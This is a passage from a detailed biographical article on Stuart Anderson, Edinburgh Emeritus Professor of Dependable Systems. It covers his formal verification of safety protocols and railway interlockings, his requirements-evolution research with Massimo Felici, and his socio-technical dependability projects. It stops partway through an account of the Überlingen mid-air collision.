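# Stuart Anderson, Edinburgh professor of dependable systems: career and work

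## Education, posts and present role

Stuart Anderson is a computer scientist and Emeritus Professor of Dependable Systems in the School of Informatics at the University of Edinburgh. He joined the university in 1986 and retired around the beginning of 2026. He first worked on parsing and mathematical proofs about programs, then on how organisations make computer systems safe or unsafe, and since about 2020 he has worked on the governance of autonomous systems and medical AI.

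Dependability is the degree to which reliance on a system is justified. It covers reliability, safety, availability and security, which can conflict. For example, a railway signalling system that turns every signal red whenever a sensor flickers is safe but often unavailable. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause other unacceptable harm. Many such systems now depend on large amounts of software. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, put the code in modern cars and aircraft at millions of lines.

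Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that a design or program has stated properties. A proof covers every case within the specification, whereas testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. Davenport (2019) writes in *Formal Methods and CyberSecurity* that tens of millions of people trust their lives every day to safety-critical systems that rest on formal proofs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It may include formal proofs, test results and operating records.

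A socio-technical system is people, organisations and technology considered as a whole. In *My professional career*, Sommerville writes that he moved from a technical to a socio-technical view of software in the early 1990s. Anderson, who had been a research student at Heriot-Watt University while Sommerville lectured there, made the same shift in his work during the 1990s.

Anderson has described his aim in similar terms for about 25 years. *Overview of interests*, a University of Edinburgh project page from around 2000, describes his interest in how people are justified in placing confidence in programmable systems. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, whose entries end in 2011, he writes that he wants to change the way people design, deploy and use systems, so that the systems "evidently justify the trust we put in them". The same paragraph was still on his University of Edinburgh research profile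 in March 2026. The word "evidently" means that even a system that never fails falls short of this standard if nobody could have shown beforehand why it should not fail.

### Heriot-Watt and Gothenburg

Anderson's CV is the fullest source for his career up to 2011, though in places he is plainly arguing a case. For example, he writes that his grants demonstrate his capacity to be a role model for interdisciplinary research. The University of Edinburgh's *Electronic Senate* (2026) is the main source for the later years. This set of papers includes the minute proposing him for the emeritus title, which is unlikely to mention failures because it is a nomination.

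Anderson entered Heriot-Watt, in Edinburgh, in 1970 and received an upper second-class BSc in Computer Science in 1974. He worked on a PhD there until 1977 but never submitted a thesis. He says his interests changed when he took up a research post and the new project kept him fully occupied. The Senate papers of 2026 still list BSc as the only degree after his name.

He was a research associate at Heriot-Watt from 1977 to 1979 and then a lecturer there. His first papers, with Roland Backhouse, were on how a compiler can repair a syntax error and carry on reading the program. In 1982 he took a year's leave to be a visiting researcher in Gothenburg, Sweden, with the Programming Methodology Group led by Bengt Nordström and Jan Smith.

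Anderson calls this the leading group of its day in type theory and functional programming. The group's own history supports a similar claim. According to Chalmers' *Programming Logic in Göteborg, a summary for TFR*, its research began in 1980, and it and Robert Constable's group at Cornell were the first two to apply Per Martin-Löf's type theory to computer science. In *Programming in Martin-Löf's Type Theory*, Nordström, Petersson and Smith (1990) recall that two of them took the train to Stockholm to discuss the idea with Martin-Löf.

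Martin-Löf, a Swedish logician, had wanted to clarify constructive mathematics, in which proving that something exists requires showing how to construct it. In his theory every proposition is a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. Logicians call this the Curry-Howard correspondence. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that for every x there is a y with some property is a function that takes any x and returns a y, together with a proof that this y has the property.

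This matters to programmers because a specification can also be a type. As Nordström, Petersson and Smith explain in *Martin-Löf's Type Theory*, the elements of the type are then the programs that satisfy the specification. Take sorting. The specification is the type

$$\Pi(x : \mathrm{List})\ \Sigma(y : \mathrm{List})\ \ \mathrm{Ordered}(y) \times \mathrm{Perm}(x, y)$$

where Π stands for "for every", Σ for "there is" and × for "and", and Perm(x, y) means that y has exactly the entries of x in some order. Anyone who constructs an object of this type has written a function that accepts any list and returns a sorted one, with the evidence attached. Strip off the evidence and what remains is a sorting program. A computer can check mechanically that the object really has this type. The programmer therefore builds the program and its proof together, and does not finish the one before attempting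 the other.

The method is laborious, and Chalmers researchers themselves call completely formal proofs a major challenge for any non-trivial problem. The method also doesn't protect against a bad specification. If the type above omitted Perm(x, y), a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy it, because an empty list is sorted.

The year's influence is easier to see in the work of Anderson's students than in his own publication list, where no title mentions type theory. Paul Chisholm's 1987 thesis was on finite sets in constructive type theory, and Savitri Maharaj's, ten years later, used type theory to analyse modular specifications. According to Chalmers' *The Programming Logic Group in Göteborg*, the Gothenburg group was also interested in functional languages and process calculi (mathematical notations for programs that run side by side and exchange messages). Process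 calculi are closer to what Anderson did next, when he used models of processes to check industrial safety systems.

### Edinburgh from 1986

Anderson went back to Heriot-Watt in 1983 and moved to the University of Edinburgh as a lecturer in computer science on 1 October 1986. He became a senior lecturer on 1 October 1992. On 1 August 2011 the university promoted him to a personal chair in dependable systems, a professorship that a university creates for a particular person.

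In between, he spent much of his time on management. He was Deputy Head of the newly formed School of Informatics from 2000 to 2004, while leading the Edinburgh side of DIRC, a five-university research collaboration on dependability. The School was then spread over several sites, and he represented its management at King's Buildings, the science campus south of the city centre. He managed 25 computing staff from three services and oversaw the creation of a common computing system for the School. After a fire in 2002, he coordinated building work in three university buildings so that the School could continue operating and expand.

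He also helped write the bids that brought the National e-Science Centre to Edinburgh. E-science was then the name for research that shares data and computing power over fast networks. The centre came with £5.5 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and related bids brought £1.67 million for campus networking and £2.3 million for a data project called eDIKT. His share in this is hard to measure, because he calls himself a core contributor but does not mark himself as principal investigator on any of the three awards. According to the University of Edinburgh's minute, he played a central role and was the centre's first Regional Director, a post that does not appear in his CV.

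The two documents differ more on the British University in Dubai, where Anderson represented Edinburgh in negotiations. The minute credits him with steering the informatics programme through approval by the Dubai education ministry, but Anderson wrote that the final outcome had been disappointing. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since an approved programme can still disappoint. He also wrote frankly about spending the whole of 2009 on a six-nation European bid worth 25 million euros a year for fifteen years. It reached interviews in Budapest but lost to the only other remaining bid.

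Anderson became Director of Teaching in August 2006, after a sabbatical year and a break from administrative duties. The School admitted 95 undergraduates that year, its lowest intake ever. He planned the move of all its teaching to the city centre, which took place a year before the School's new building there was complete, and worked on the layout of the teaching rooms. He and the administrators also reorganised the teaching office so that any member of staff could deal with most queries on the spot. By his account, the undergraduate intake later reached 180, then fell to around 100 under tight limits on recruitment, alongside about 220 master's students. He credits the recovery partly to a recruitment strategy he drew up with his colleague Barbara Webb, though the move and wider demand for computing degrees may also have contributed. He acknowledges that students still gave the School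 low marks for feedback on their work.

The record is thinner after 2011. As director of the Scottish Informatics and Computer Science Alliance (SICSA), which pooled research across 14 Scottish institutions, Anderson wrote an editorial for its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). SICSA's first phase of funding was about to end, and he was preparing the members for a second, which would run to July 2020. According to the University of Edinburgh's minute, he held the directorship twice. He also wrote the successful proposal for a Scottish digital health innovation centre, coordinated the School's switch to online teaching in 2020 and led its application for an Athena Swan Silver award, which recognises work on gender equality. The university announced the award in April 2024.

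### Doctoral students

Anderson writes that his group averaged three researchers and two PhD students over twenty years. His list of students up to 2011 includes sixteen who had completed PhDs, one whose thesis was under revision and two who had just begun. It also includes two MPhil students, whose supervision he took over after they had run into difficulties, and one student who took a master's by research. According to the Senate minute, he supervised around 25 PhD students over his career.

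Most of the theses up to and including 2000 are in logic and the semantics of programming languages, such as *Linear Logic and Petri Nets* and *The structure of call-by-value*. Matthew Morley's thesis on the design of railway interlocking (1996) is the clearest case of theory applied to a safety-critical system. An early exception is Eloina Pelaez's 1988 thesis, *A Gift from Pandora's Box: The Software Crisis*. The subjects shift after 2000. Massimo Felici, later a close collaborator, wrote on how a system's requirements change over time (2004), Tiejun Ma on detecting crashes and recoveries in distributed systems (2007), and Kate Ho on requirements work in e-science projects. A student who started in 2011 was working on telecare.

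Anderson argues that his research had its effect mainly through direct work with companies and through students and researchers who went into industry, because applied interdisciplinary work is hard to publish in prominent journals. His list partly supports this. It gives a later job for eleven of the sixteen people. Six of those jobs are in industry, but only two of the six are clearly in safety work. Five of the eleven stayed in universities, including Kees Goossens, who became a full professor at Eindhoven.

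### Present title and affiliation

Anderson no longer holds the chair. In early 2026, Edinburgh's Senate, the university's highest academic body, approved his nomination as Emeritus Professor of Dependable Systems, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Confirmed Report of e-Senate held 28 January-11 February 2026* (2026). The title is an honorary one for retired professors. The nomination gives no date for his retirement, but Senate was considering only people who had recently retired or were about to.

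Web pages were slower to change than his title, so some still call him a professor rather than an emeritus professor. In January 2026, the University of Edinburgh's *Academic Staff* list for the Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science still gave his personal chair and an office. By May he was no longer on the *Academic Staff* list for the whole School, and in July he was on neither the laboratory's *Staff* page nor the School's page of the same name. His absence means little, because two other Informatics professors, Stephen Gilmore and Perdita Stevens, received the emeritus title at the same meeting, and of the three only Stevens was on the July lists.

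His institute memberships are less certain. Anderson's undated homepage, *Stuart Anderson*, places him in both the Laboratory for Foundations of Computer Science and the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute. The University of Edinburgh's *Stuart Anderson* (2025), a staff page of 12 August, gives only the laboratory, as does the January 2026 list. The laboratory was his affiliation in his last months in the chair, and no later staff list places him in any institute.

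According to the University of Edinburgh's minute, Anderson plans to keep studying information infrastructures for health and care, particularly how to introduce machine learning and manage the data that patients generate, with the aim of preventing chronic conditions. He also plans to keep supervising PhD students and to stay involved with the Usher Institute, which works on health, and ISSTI, Edinburgh's institute for social studies of science and technology.

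## Formal methods for safety-critical software

Anderson's papers with Roland Backhouse on repairing syntax errors appeared between 1979 and 1983. A parser is the part of a compiler that reads a program symbol by symbol and checks it against the grammar of the language. When it reaches a symbol the grammar does not allow there, it can either stop, so that the programmer learns of only one mistake per run, or edit the text and read on. Mauney and Fischer, in *A Forward Move Algorithm for LL and LR Parsers*, note that more than one repair is usually possible, so many methods assign each edit a penalty and choose the repair with the lowest penalty.

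A locally least-cost repair is the set of edits with the lowest total weight, made at the point of the error, that lets the parser accept one more symbol of the original text. For example, the Pascal fragment `if x > 3 y := 4` is missing `then`, so the parser stops at `y`. Inserting `then` would let it continue, but so would inserting `+`, because `3 + y` is a legal expression. If `+` has the lower weight, the parser inserts it and reaches a second error at `:=`. Searching for the lowest-weight repair of the whole program could avoid this, but would take much more computation.

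The choice of costs therefore matters a lot. In *An Assessment of Locally Least-Cost Error Recovery* (1983), Anderson, Backhouse and colleagues described a tool that takes a grammar and a table of edit costs and generates a parser with built-in error recovery. They assessed the technique on more than 100 example programs and compared it with another local method.

### Checking protocols with Glenn Bruns

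Anderson turned to safety at Edinburgh. From 1989 to 1992 he held a research council grant of £241,343 called "Mathematically Proven Safety Software". An interim Ministry of Defence standard created some official demand for such work by making formal methods compulsory for safety-critical software in defence equipment. But Morley (1996) recalls in *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* that in 1991 there was little published evidence of successful industrial use.

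Anderson's main collaborator in these years was Glenn Bruns, also at Edinburgh. In *The Formalization and Analysis of a Communications Protocol* (1994), they examined MSMIE, a protocol for processors that exchange data through shared memory. Its designers intended it for nuclear safety systems, among other uses. According to Klata and Bułak's lecture slides, *Multiprocessor Shared-Memory Information Exchange*, Westinghouse developed the protocol and the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England uses it.

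In MSMIE, one processor writes data and others read it. A reader must never see half-updated data, and no processor may wait long for another, so the protocol can't lock the memory during every read and write. As Klata and Bułak explain, it instead uses three buffers, each with one of four labels. The writer fills the "slave" buffer, while readers use the "master" buffer. The "newest" buffer holds the latest complete data, and a spare buffer is "idle". When the writer finishes, its buffer becomes the newest and the writer moves to an idle one. If no other processor is reading, a reader takes the newest buffer. Otherwise, it uses the buffer that the others are already reading.

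Under that last rule, if two readers each always start a new read before the other has finished, the old buffer is always in use. Every new read therefore joins it, and neither reader ever gets the values the writer has stored since.

Anderson and Bruns found that the protocol lacked an important liveness property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, in this case that some reader eventually reads what the writer has written. The finding does not mean the reactor was unsafe, because in operation the system checked extra constraints to avoid such problems. They also designed a modified protocol and showed that it has the property even without those constraints. According to Klata and Bułak, the modification adds a fourth buffer and a fifth label, so that new readers can move to newer data while earlier readers finish with the old.

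Anderson and Bruns wrote the protocol in CCS, the process calculus of their Edinburgh colleague Robin Milner. Each component becomes a process with a list of the actions it can take next, and combining the processes in parallel gives every order in which those actions can occur. They wrote the desired properties in the modal mu-calculus, a logic for statements about what can or must happen along a sequence of actions, and used a program called the Concurrency Workbench for part of the checking. Bicarregui later built on their description in *A Model Oriented Analysis of a Communications Protocol*, trying other ways of representing the protocol's data.

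Anderson writes in his CV that he analysed how a protocol central to controlling the Sizewell B reactor could fail. The protocol is almost certainly MSMIE, though the description of its importance is his own.

Bruns's separate study of a British Rail design shows the method's difficulties more clearly. British Rail's computerised signalling system, Solid State Interlocking, sends every signal and set of points its current command about once a second. If the messages stop, the trackside equipment goes to a safe state, with signals at red. This requires a fast cable, which is expensive over long distances, so the design replaced it with a slow link and a converter at each end that imitates the fast cable. If the slow link broke, the far converter could go on repeating old commands, and the signals would not turn red.

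Bruns, in *A Case Study in Safety-Critical Design*, reduced each message to a pulse with no content and let the link hold one message in each direction. He then added a clock. Each converter sends at least one pulse per tick and counts the ticks since it last received a pulse. If the count passes a limit, the converter declares a failure and stops sending. The model had 3,842 states, few enough for the Workbench to search.

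The system always detected a broken link, as long as the clock kept ticking. Bruns also had to check that the link in his model could break, because a model in which nothing fails would pass the same test. Some checks would have taken the Workbench more than a day on a powerful workstation. For these he hid the irrelevant actions, in one case cutting the model to 641 states, and proved by hand that the answer carried over to the full model. Even so, he could not check that a converter goes silent after detecting a failure, which is the step that turns the signals red.

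The check for false alarms failed only because, in the model, the event that announces a break comes slightly after the break itself, so a converter could notice the break before the announcement. Bruns settled for the weaker result that if either event happens, the other eventually follows. Anderson had a smaller part in this study. Bruns thanks him for comments, and the grant that paid for the work appears to be Anderson's, although the two men give its title slightly differently.

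### Railway interlocking

An interlocking is the part of a signalling system that prevents a signaller from sending trains along conflicting routes. The following example is an illustration and far simpler than any real interlocking. Routes A and B share a stretch of track, and the interlocking must never set both at once. It has three rules:

- On a request for A, if the shared track is free, set A and lock the track.
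- On a request for B, if the shared track is free, set B and lock the track.
- When the train has passed, cancel its route and free the track.

A checker starts with neither route set and the track free. It applies every rule that can apply, records each new state, and repeats the process from each one until no new states appear.

| State | Route A | Route B | Shared track | Possible next states |
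|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not set | not set | free | 2, 3 |
| 2 | set | not set | locked | 1 |
| 3 | not set | set | locked | 1 |

Three yes-or-no values allow eight combinations, but the rules produce only these three states, and none of them has both routes set. If an engineer leaves the condition out of the rule for B, a request for B in state 2 leads to a new state with both routes set. The checker stops there and reports the path as a request for A followed by a request for B. An engineer can replay that path to see what went wrong.

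Matthew Morley, Anderson's PhD student, applied this kind of reasoning to Solid State Interlocking. Every installation runs the same small program, about 20,000 bytes long, with "geographic data" for its own piece of railway. The data consist largely of if-then rules like those above. The rule for one route in Morley's thesis tests two sets of points and two opposing stretches of route before it locks anything. Morley argues that preparing such data is very much like programming, and that engineers inspecting them by eye can easily miss serious errors.

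He first translated the data into CCS and searched the states, but this worked only for small examples. A single interlocking can receive up to 512 yes-or-no inputs in each cycle of about a second. Morley quotes an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>500</sup> reachable states for a comparable Dutch system.

He therefore proved that each rule leads from any safe state to another safe state, instead of working out which states the system could reach. If the system also starts in a safe state, it always remains safe. The number of proofs depends on the number of rules, which is far smaller than the number of states.

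This kind of proof can fail even when the rules are correct, because it also covers states the interlocking can never reach. In the illustration, one such state has A set but the shared track free. It counts as safe because only one route is set, but a request for B would then set both. The remedy is to prove the stronger property that the two routes are never both set and that the track is locked whenever either is set. All three rules preserve this property. Morley built a prototype that used a theorem prover to carry out such proofs automatically.

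Morley also studied routes that cross from one interlocking's territory into another's. The first interlocking sends the second a request to lock its half of the route, and waits for a reply before locking its own half. If the two get out of step, only half the route may be ready, which can derail a train. Morley found what he calls moderately serious design flaws in this protocol. His model showed the conditions under which they could occur, and he proved that a simple change removes them with negligible effect on performance.

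Anderson writes in his CV that he and Morley worked with British Rail on a scalable way to verify interlockings. Morley describes a looser connection. He began his research by consulting Ian Mitchell of British Rail Research, but then proceeded independently of the company's own work on the same problem. He writes that his results had already influenced the industry directly and indirectly, which is a weaker claim than saying British Rail adopted his method.

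### From the model to the installed system

A proof about a model does not establish that the installed system behaves like the model. Morley's proofs concern the geographic data. They assume that the program interprets the data according to his definitions, and they do not show that the processors, cables and train detectors work. He accepts that engineers must still test the final combination of program and data at each site, though he expects proof to remove the need for much of the other testing.

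Bruns acknowledged the same gap, calling his failure to show that the proved properties would also hold in actual implementations probably the biggest shortcoming of his study. His model left out real time and probability, and it assumed that a broken link delivers nothing, whereas a real one might deliver garbage.

The property can also be wrong. Morley criticises Wong's earlier proof that no two conflicting routes could be set together. Wong had used the same definition of "conflict" to build the model and to state the property. If that definition had omitted a pair of routes that cross, the proof would still have succeeded even though the model allowed trains to collide.

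*Validating Safety Models with Fault Trees* (1993), by Bruns and Anderson, gives a way to check a model of a system against a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident. Safety engineers draw up the tree separately from the model. Bruns and Anderson translated fault trees into temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, and defined what it means for a model to be consistent with a tree. If the tree shows a failure leading to an accident and the model shows the same failure doing no harm, at least one of them is wrong. The method works even when the model lacks some of the events in the tree, but it cannot detect a failure missing from both.

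### Diagrams for programmable controllers

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs machinery such as valves and pumps. Engineers often program it with diagrams because they used similar ones for the wired circuits it replaced. Anderson and Tourlas (1997), in *Diagrams and programming languages for programmable controllers*, point out that the technology behind the notation has changed radically, so an expert's reading of a diagram can differ from what the controller does, even though keeping the old notation should reduce mistakes.

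For example, a diagram may have two blocks that feed their outputs to each other. An engineer used to wired circuits will assume the blocks work simultaneously. A controller typically runs one block and then the other, so the first block uses a value left over from the previous cycle. Changing the order can change the result, even though the diagram looks the same and nobody has made a programming mistake in the usual sense.

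Anderson and Konstantinos Tourlas, then his PhD student, studied the international standard for these languages, IEC 1131-3, which includes both a diagram language and a text language. Morley had complained a year earlier that the standard left the relationship between the two entirely informal. Anderson and Tourlas wrote equations specifying when two programs in an idealised version of the text language are equivalent, and proved that the diagrams capture exactly this equivalence. Programmers who work with diagrams can therefore ignore insignificant differences between texts. The result applies only to the idealised language, so it does not guarantee that any manufacturer's controller follows the diagram.

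Tourlas extended this work in his thesis, *Diagrammatic Representations in Domain-Specific Languages*, which treats programs in specialised languages as descriptions of a problem in the user's own terms rather than as instructions to a machine. He and Anderson also wrote two papers with John Power on higraphs, diagrams in which boxes can contain other boxes. One of these papers is about what happens when a reader "zooms out" and hides the contents of a box.

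Anderson writes in his CV that errors his group's theory predicted have since appeared in real controller programs and could have caused accidents, but he gives no examples. He also helped write guidance on using programmable controllers in safety systems for EWICS, a European working group on industrial computer safety, and says that industry used it widely. The guidance dates from 1996, a year before he and Tourlas published their proof, so at most it drew on their work in progress.

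### Work with companies

Anderson's CV is the only source for his work with Praxis, a British safety software company. He writes that his group successfully analysed a recovery protocol, the procedure for returning a system to normal after a fault, in an air traffic information system. None of his listed publications mentions this work in its title. Companies often keep such work confidential, so the lack of a paper is not evidence against the claim, but without one outsiders cannot judge what the analysis found.

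Anderson's work on aircraft engines is better documented. He reports consulting for Lucas Aerospace on formal support for the control and software engineers who develop engine control systems. On its project page from around 2000, the University of Edinburgh also describes him as working on formal reasoning for digital engine controllers. The most closely related publications are three papers from 1998 and 1999 on generating code from formal specifications, written with P. Garbett, J. P. Parkes and M. Shackleton. One is subtitled "A Process Improvement Experiment", and an EU project on a similar subject ran from 1998 to 2000. Edinburgh's share of that project's 200,000 ecus was only 10,000, so the university was probably a minor partner.

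The longest industrial collaboration was with Adelard, a London safety consultancy. From 1993 to 1997 Anderson led a £139,956 Teaching Company Scheme, a government-backed partnership for transferring university expertise to a firm, to enable Adelard to carry out formal proofs itself. Anderson writes that Adelard became one of the few firms willing to verify systems formally at a fixed price. That would be an achievement, since a firm that quotes a fixed price bears the loss if a proof takes longer than expected. He also says that his group's prototype diagram tools influenced ASCAD, Adelard's software for drawing up safety cases. Tourlas later worked at the firm. The scheme and its funding are well documented, but both statements about its effects are Anderson's own.

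### Failure detectors, 2007 to 2010

Anderson continued his formal work after he began studying organisations. Between 2003 and 2006 he and Juliana Küster-Filipe published on logics for time and knowledge, including ways to guarantee that a system acts only on data that are still current. He then published two papers in 2007 and one in 2010 with his PhD student Tiejun Ma and with Jane Hillston, an Edinburgh specialist in modelling the performance of computer systems.

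These three papers are about failure detectors, programs that monitor other computers and report when one has crashed. A typical detector expects a regular message and raises an alarm if none arrives within a set time. Shortening this limit catches crashes sooner but produces more false alarms when the network is slow. Ma, Hillston and Anderson considered computers that can recover after a crash, which makes detection harder. If a computer sends a message every second and the detector waits three seconds, the detector may miss a crash when the computer restarts within two seconds, even though the computer has lost whatever it was doing.

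Bruns had examined only whether the railway link would eventually detect a failure, and his model could not express how long detection would take. Ma, Hillston and Anderson studied the quality of service of failure detection, including its speed and accuracy. Anderson thought this particularly important for grid and cloud computing, where one task may depend on many machines.

He marks seven publications in his CV as his most significant, and two of them are from this collaboration. The others include the 1981 paper on parsing, the MSMIE analysis and a 1998 paper with Tourlas on designing languages to make proof easier. All seven are technical, although he also writes there that his work at the time emphasised the socio-technical nature of systems.

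## Studying technology and organisations together

Anderson writes in his CV that his research began by trying to control technical failure through modelling. It "quickly became obvious", he says, that the organisation around a system largely determines which possible failures get priority. He also came to see organisations as a major source of both failure and resilience, and concluded that many failures arise when different specialists misunderstand one another.

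Suppose a hospital's bed-tracking software shows a bed as free while a patient is still in it. A nurse who phones the ward before sending anyone up will catch the error. If the hospital then cuts the staff who make those calls, the errors will start to delay patients, even though the software hasn't changed. And if ward staff are too busy to update the screen until the end of a shift, the organisation is causing the errors. Proving the software correct would not reveal that the ward's workload causes errors or that the phone calls catch them.

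### Before 2000

Anderson was interested in the social side of technology by 1988, when his student Eloina Pelaez finished her thesis on the software crisis, so his career does not divide neatly into formal methods until about 2000 and social research afterwards. In his CV he says he has worked closely since 1982 with Donald MacKenzie and Robin Williams, who study the sociology of technology at Edinburgh. That year is doubtful, because he did not join Edinburgh until 1986. It may be a slip for 1992, when he says his work on the social side of standards began.

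The 1992 work was a four-year project called "Social Processes in the Development of High-Integrity Computer Systems". The science and social science research councils paid £139,118 for it. Anderson does not list himself as its principal investigator. The project compared how standards come about in different fields. He writes that it influenced standards through Adelard, the safety consultancy, which wrote the military standards for safety-critical software and the government's SafeIT policy. He doesn't say which parts of either document changed as a result.

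During the same years, he and Glenn Bruns were publishing their proofs about protocols. He also led a larger project on communication in safety cases, worth £604,834, from 1993 to 1996. Its subtitle was "A Semantic Approach", so he was applying theory from formal methods to a problem of communication between people. His colleague Corin Gurr worked on similar questions and, according to the University of Edinburgh, combined studies of industrial practice with formal and cognitive analysis of the notations engineers use to explain designs to each other.

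Anderson was still combining the two kinds of work in 2003, when he, Juliana Küster-Filipe and Massimo Felici applied a logic of time and knowledge to the dependability of socio-technical systems. Social research had therefore developed alongside the formal work for at least a decade before it became the larger part of his work.

### DIRC and INDEED

Most of that growth came with DIRC, the Dependability Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration, which ran from July 2000 to June 2006. Its members were City, Edinburgh, Lancaster, Newcastle and York universities. Anderson writes that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded five such collaborations from more than 120 initial proposals. He gives DIRC's budget as £7,331,719, with £1.5 million for Edinburgh and a separate £200,000 for five PhD studentships. An early report in Times Higher Education put the total at £6.8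 million. The Centre for Software Reliability's *DIRC* (2004) gives City's share as £1.2 million.

Anderson led the Edinburgh part. The University of Edinburgh's *Interdisciplinary Research Collaboration on Dependability* lists MacKenzie, Williams and Luciana D'Adderio as participants from the social sciences. Informatics contributed Rob Procter, Mark Hartswood and others who studied how people use computers at work. Anderson also built a wider group, the Social Informatics Cluster, which met weekly and drew in the Business School and engineers.

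According to the University of York's *INDEED*, DIRC's premise was that dependability belongs to a computing system together with the environments in which people buy, develop and use it. Designers therefore have to study those environments too. Michael Harrison of York told Times Higher Education that air traffic controllers change strategy as traffic increases, from guiding aircraft individually to stacking them. Software designed around only one of these strategies could hinder controllers when they switch to the other. Automation that takes over tasks without the controllers' knowledge is also risky, because they may then enter the wrong commands.

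The best evidence for the premise is in *Trust in Technology* (2006), a DIRC book edited by Clarke, Hardstone and colleagues. In it, Gillian Hardstone, D'Adderio and Williams compare two organisations that used the same technology but had very different levels of reliability. Another chapter, on a large hospital trust in the north of England, describes systems that would fail a technical definition of dependability but were perfectly usable for the work, and whose shortcomings staff knew well enough to allow for. These case studies show that organisations can make such a difference, but not how often they do, and two organisations that share a technology may differ in many other ways.

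Anderson writes that the final review rated DIRC internationally leading. There is also some evidence of demand from outside universities. In 2005 the defence technology company QinetiQ and the Royal Bank of Scotland paid for three small consultancy projects, which he says arose from DIRC's results. Edinburgh received £33,000 of the £76,000 total. One project was on the dependability of a system for controlling a worldwide communications network.

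The successor project, INDEED (Interdisciplinary Design and Evaluation of Dependability), ran from July 2006 to December 2010. Edinburgh, York and City continued, and St Andrews joined. Anderson led Edinburgh's part with £393,000 from EPSRC, about a quarter of what Edinburgh had received for DIRC.

INDEED was meant to turn DIRC's ideas into methods that engineers could use. The partners planned work on four subjects: how events on different timescales affect each other, how people adapt to automation, who is responsible for what, and how much confidence a safety argument deserves. They had hoped to tie the project together with "time bands", a way of describing processes that last anything from microseconds to days. According to the University of St Andrews, they later decided that this was inappropriate across all the partners.

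The St Andrews researchers concentrated on responsibility. They drew diagrams showing each duty, the person or organisation that holds it and the resources it requires, then looked for weak points. They tried this on plans for floods and nuclear emergencies, where one agency may assume another is handling an evacuation. At Edinburgh, MacKenzie studied the stability of global financial markets under both DIRC and INDEED. Anderson says this led to work on whether market mechanisms could help large groups collaborate.

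### How requirements change

Anderson's longest collaboration of this period was with Massimo Felici, an Italian researcher. Felici first came to Edinburgh through OLOS, a European training network whose Edinburgh part Anderson led. Felici took his doctorate in 2004, partly funded by DIRC, with Anderson as principal supervisor and Perdita Stevens as second supervisor. In his acknowledgements, Felici thanks Anderson for backing "a novel and risky subject".

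In *Controlling Requirements Evolution* (2000), Anderson and Felici studied how the agreed list of what a system must do changes during a project, using the records of a project to build safety-critical software for an aircraft. Such changes matter for safety because engineers may have designed and tested the system, and argued that it is safe, based on an earlier list. Felici's *Observational Models of Requirements Evolution* (2004) gives the fullest account of the data.

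The software had to meet the most stringent level of DO-178B, the standard for software in aircraft. Its requirements went through 22 releases and covered eight functions, each with its own document. Engineers reported faults and other anomalies, and the supplier assigned any resulting changes to a particular release. Anderson and Felici could therefore count the requirements added, deleted or modified in each release.

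The number of requirements rose over the 22 releases. Felici attributes this to people splitting vague requirements into more precise ones as they understood the system better, and finding missed requirements during design and testing. Some changes only reworded a requirement for clarity. Others followed from new hardware, or removed requirements that engineers had carried over from an earlier project and no longer needed.

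An existing measure, the Requirements Maturity Index, indicates how settled a set of requirements is. It takes the total number of requirements, R, subtracts the number of changes in the current release, C, and divides the result by the total:

$$\frac{R - C}{R}$$

A score of 1 means that nothing changed. The index ignores earlier releases, so one release with few changes can make a project with many earlier changes look finished. In *Quantitative Aspects of Requirements Evolution* (2002), Anderson and Felici proposed two new indexes that take the history of changes into account. Both keep the formula but use a different C. The Requirements Stability Index subtracts all the changes made so far, and the Historical Requirements Maturity Index subtracts the average number per release.

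Suppose a project has 500 requirements and has made 200 changes over ten releases, 50 of them in the tenth. The eleventh release contains no changes.

| Index | Changes subtracted | Release 10 | Release 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements Maturity | Current release only | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Requirements Stability | All so far | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Historical Requirements Maturity | Average per release | 0.960 | 0.964 |

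The original index jumps to a perfect score, while the historical one rises only slightly. On the aircraft project, the historical index dipped at each major release and recovered as the requirements settled, which is roughly what a manager would want. The stability index fell steadily throughout. It also has a flaw, because the count of past changes can never go down. Unless the project keeps adding requirements, the score can only fall or stay level, even if changes become rare. Ten changes to one requirement also lower the score as much as one change to each of ten requirements.

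Looking at each function separately was more informative. The function describing the hardware architecture barely changed, while two others had more changes than requirements. Functions that changed a lot early tended to change less later, and vice versa. For each pair of functions, Felici also counted the anomaly reports that led to changes in both, as a sign that they depended on each other. Two functions shared five such reports, so an engineer changing one would be wise to check the other.

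Anderson and Felici thought these results supported managing requirements by product line, so that a manufacturer reuses the stable functions in its next product and plans for change in the rest. Their view is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single project, and Felici warns that other projects may show different patterns.

The counts also depend on how the company works. Felici points out that if a company's policy is to delete a requirement and write a new one instead of modifying it, the records will show many additions and deletions and no modifications. Staff may also stop recording changes properly when a deadline is close. The indexes therefore partly measure the organisation's habits, and comparing two companies by their scores could easily mislead a manager.

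Felici's second case, a smart card manufacturer, shows the organisational side more directly. He interviewed staff with a questionnaire of 152 questions and read the company's logs of problems. Managers wanted to see more of what was going on in projects, while many engineers disliked anyone controlling their work. The logs included two problems that the company could not fix by changing the program. Only two employees knew the Linux server well and neither was on call, and it was unclear who would support the system once it was live.

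### Three classes of hazard

Felici stayed at Edinburgh as a researcher after his doctorate, and he and Anderson turned to the risks of new technology more generally. Their resulting book, *Emerging Technological Risk* (2012), appeared in DIRC's series. It describes three classes of socio-technical hazard, which they call boundary, evolutionary and performativity hazards. The cases below illustrate each class.

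A boundary hazard arises when technology lets trouble spread from one organisation to another. In July 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in airspace that controllers in Zurich were managing. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their radar and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through because the phone system was under maintenance. The Zurich controller told the crew of one aircraft to descend while its collision-warning device was signalling a climb. The other aircraft's device signalled a descent, and its crew descended. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The devices worked as designed, but the controller did not know what they were signalling.

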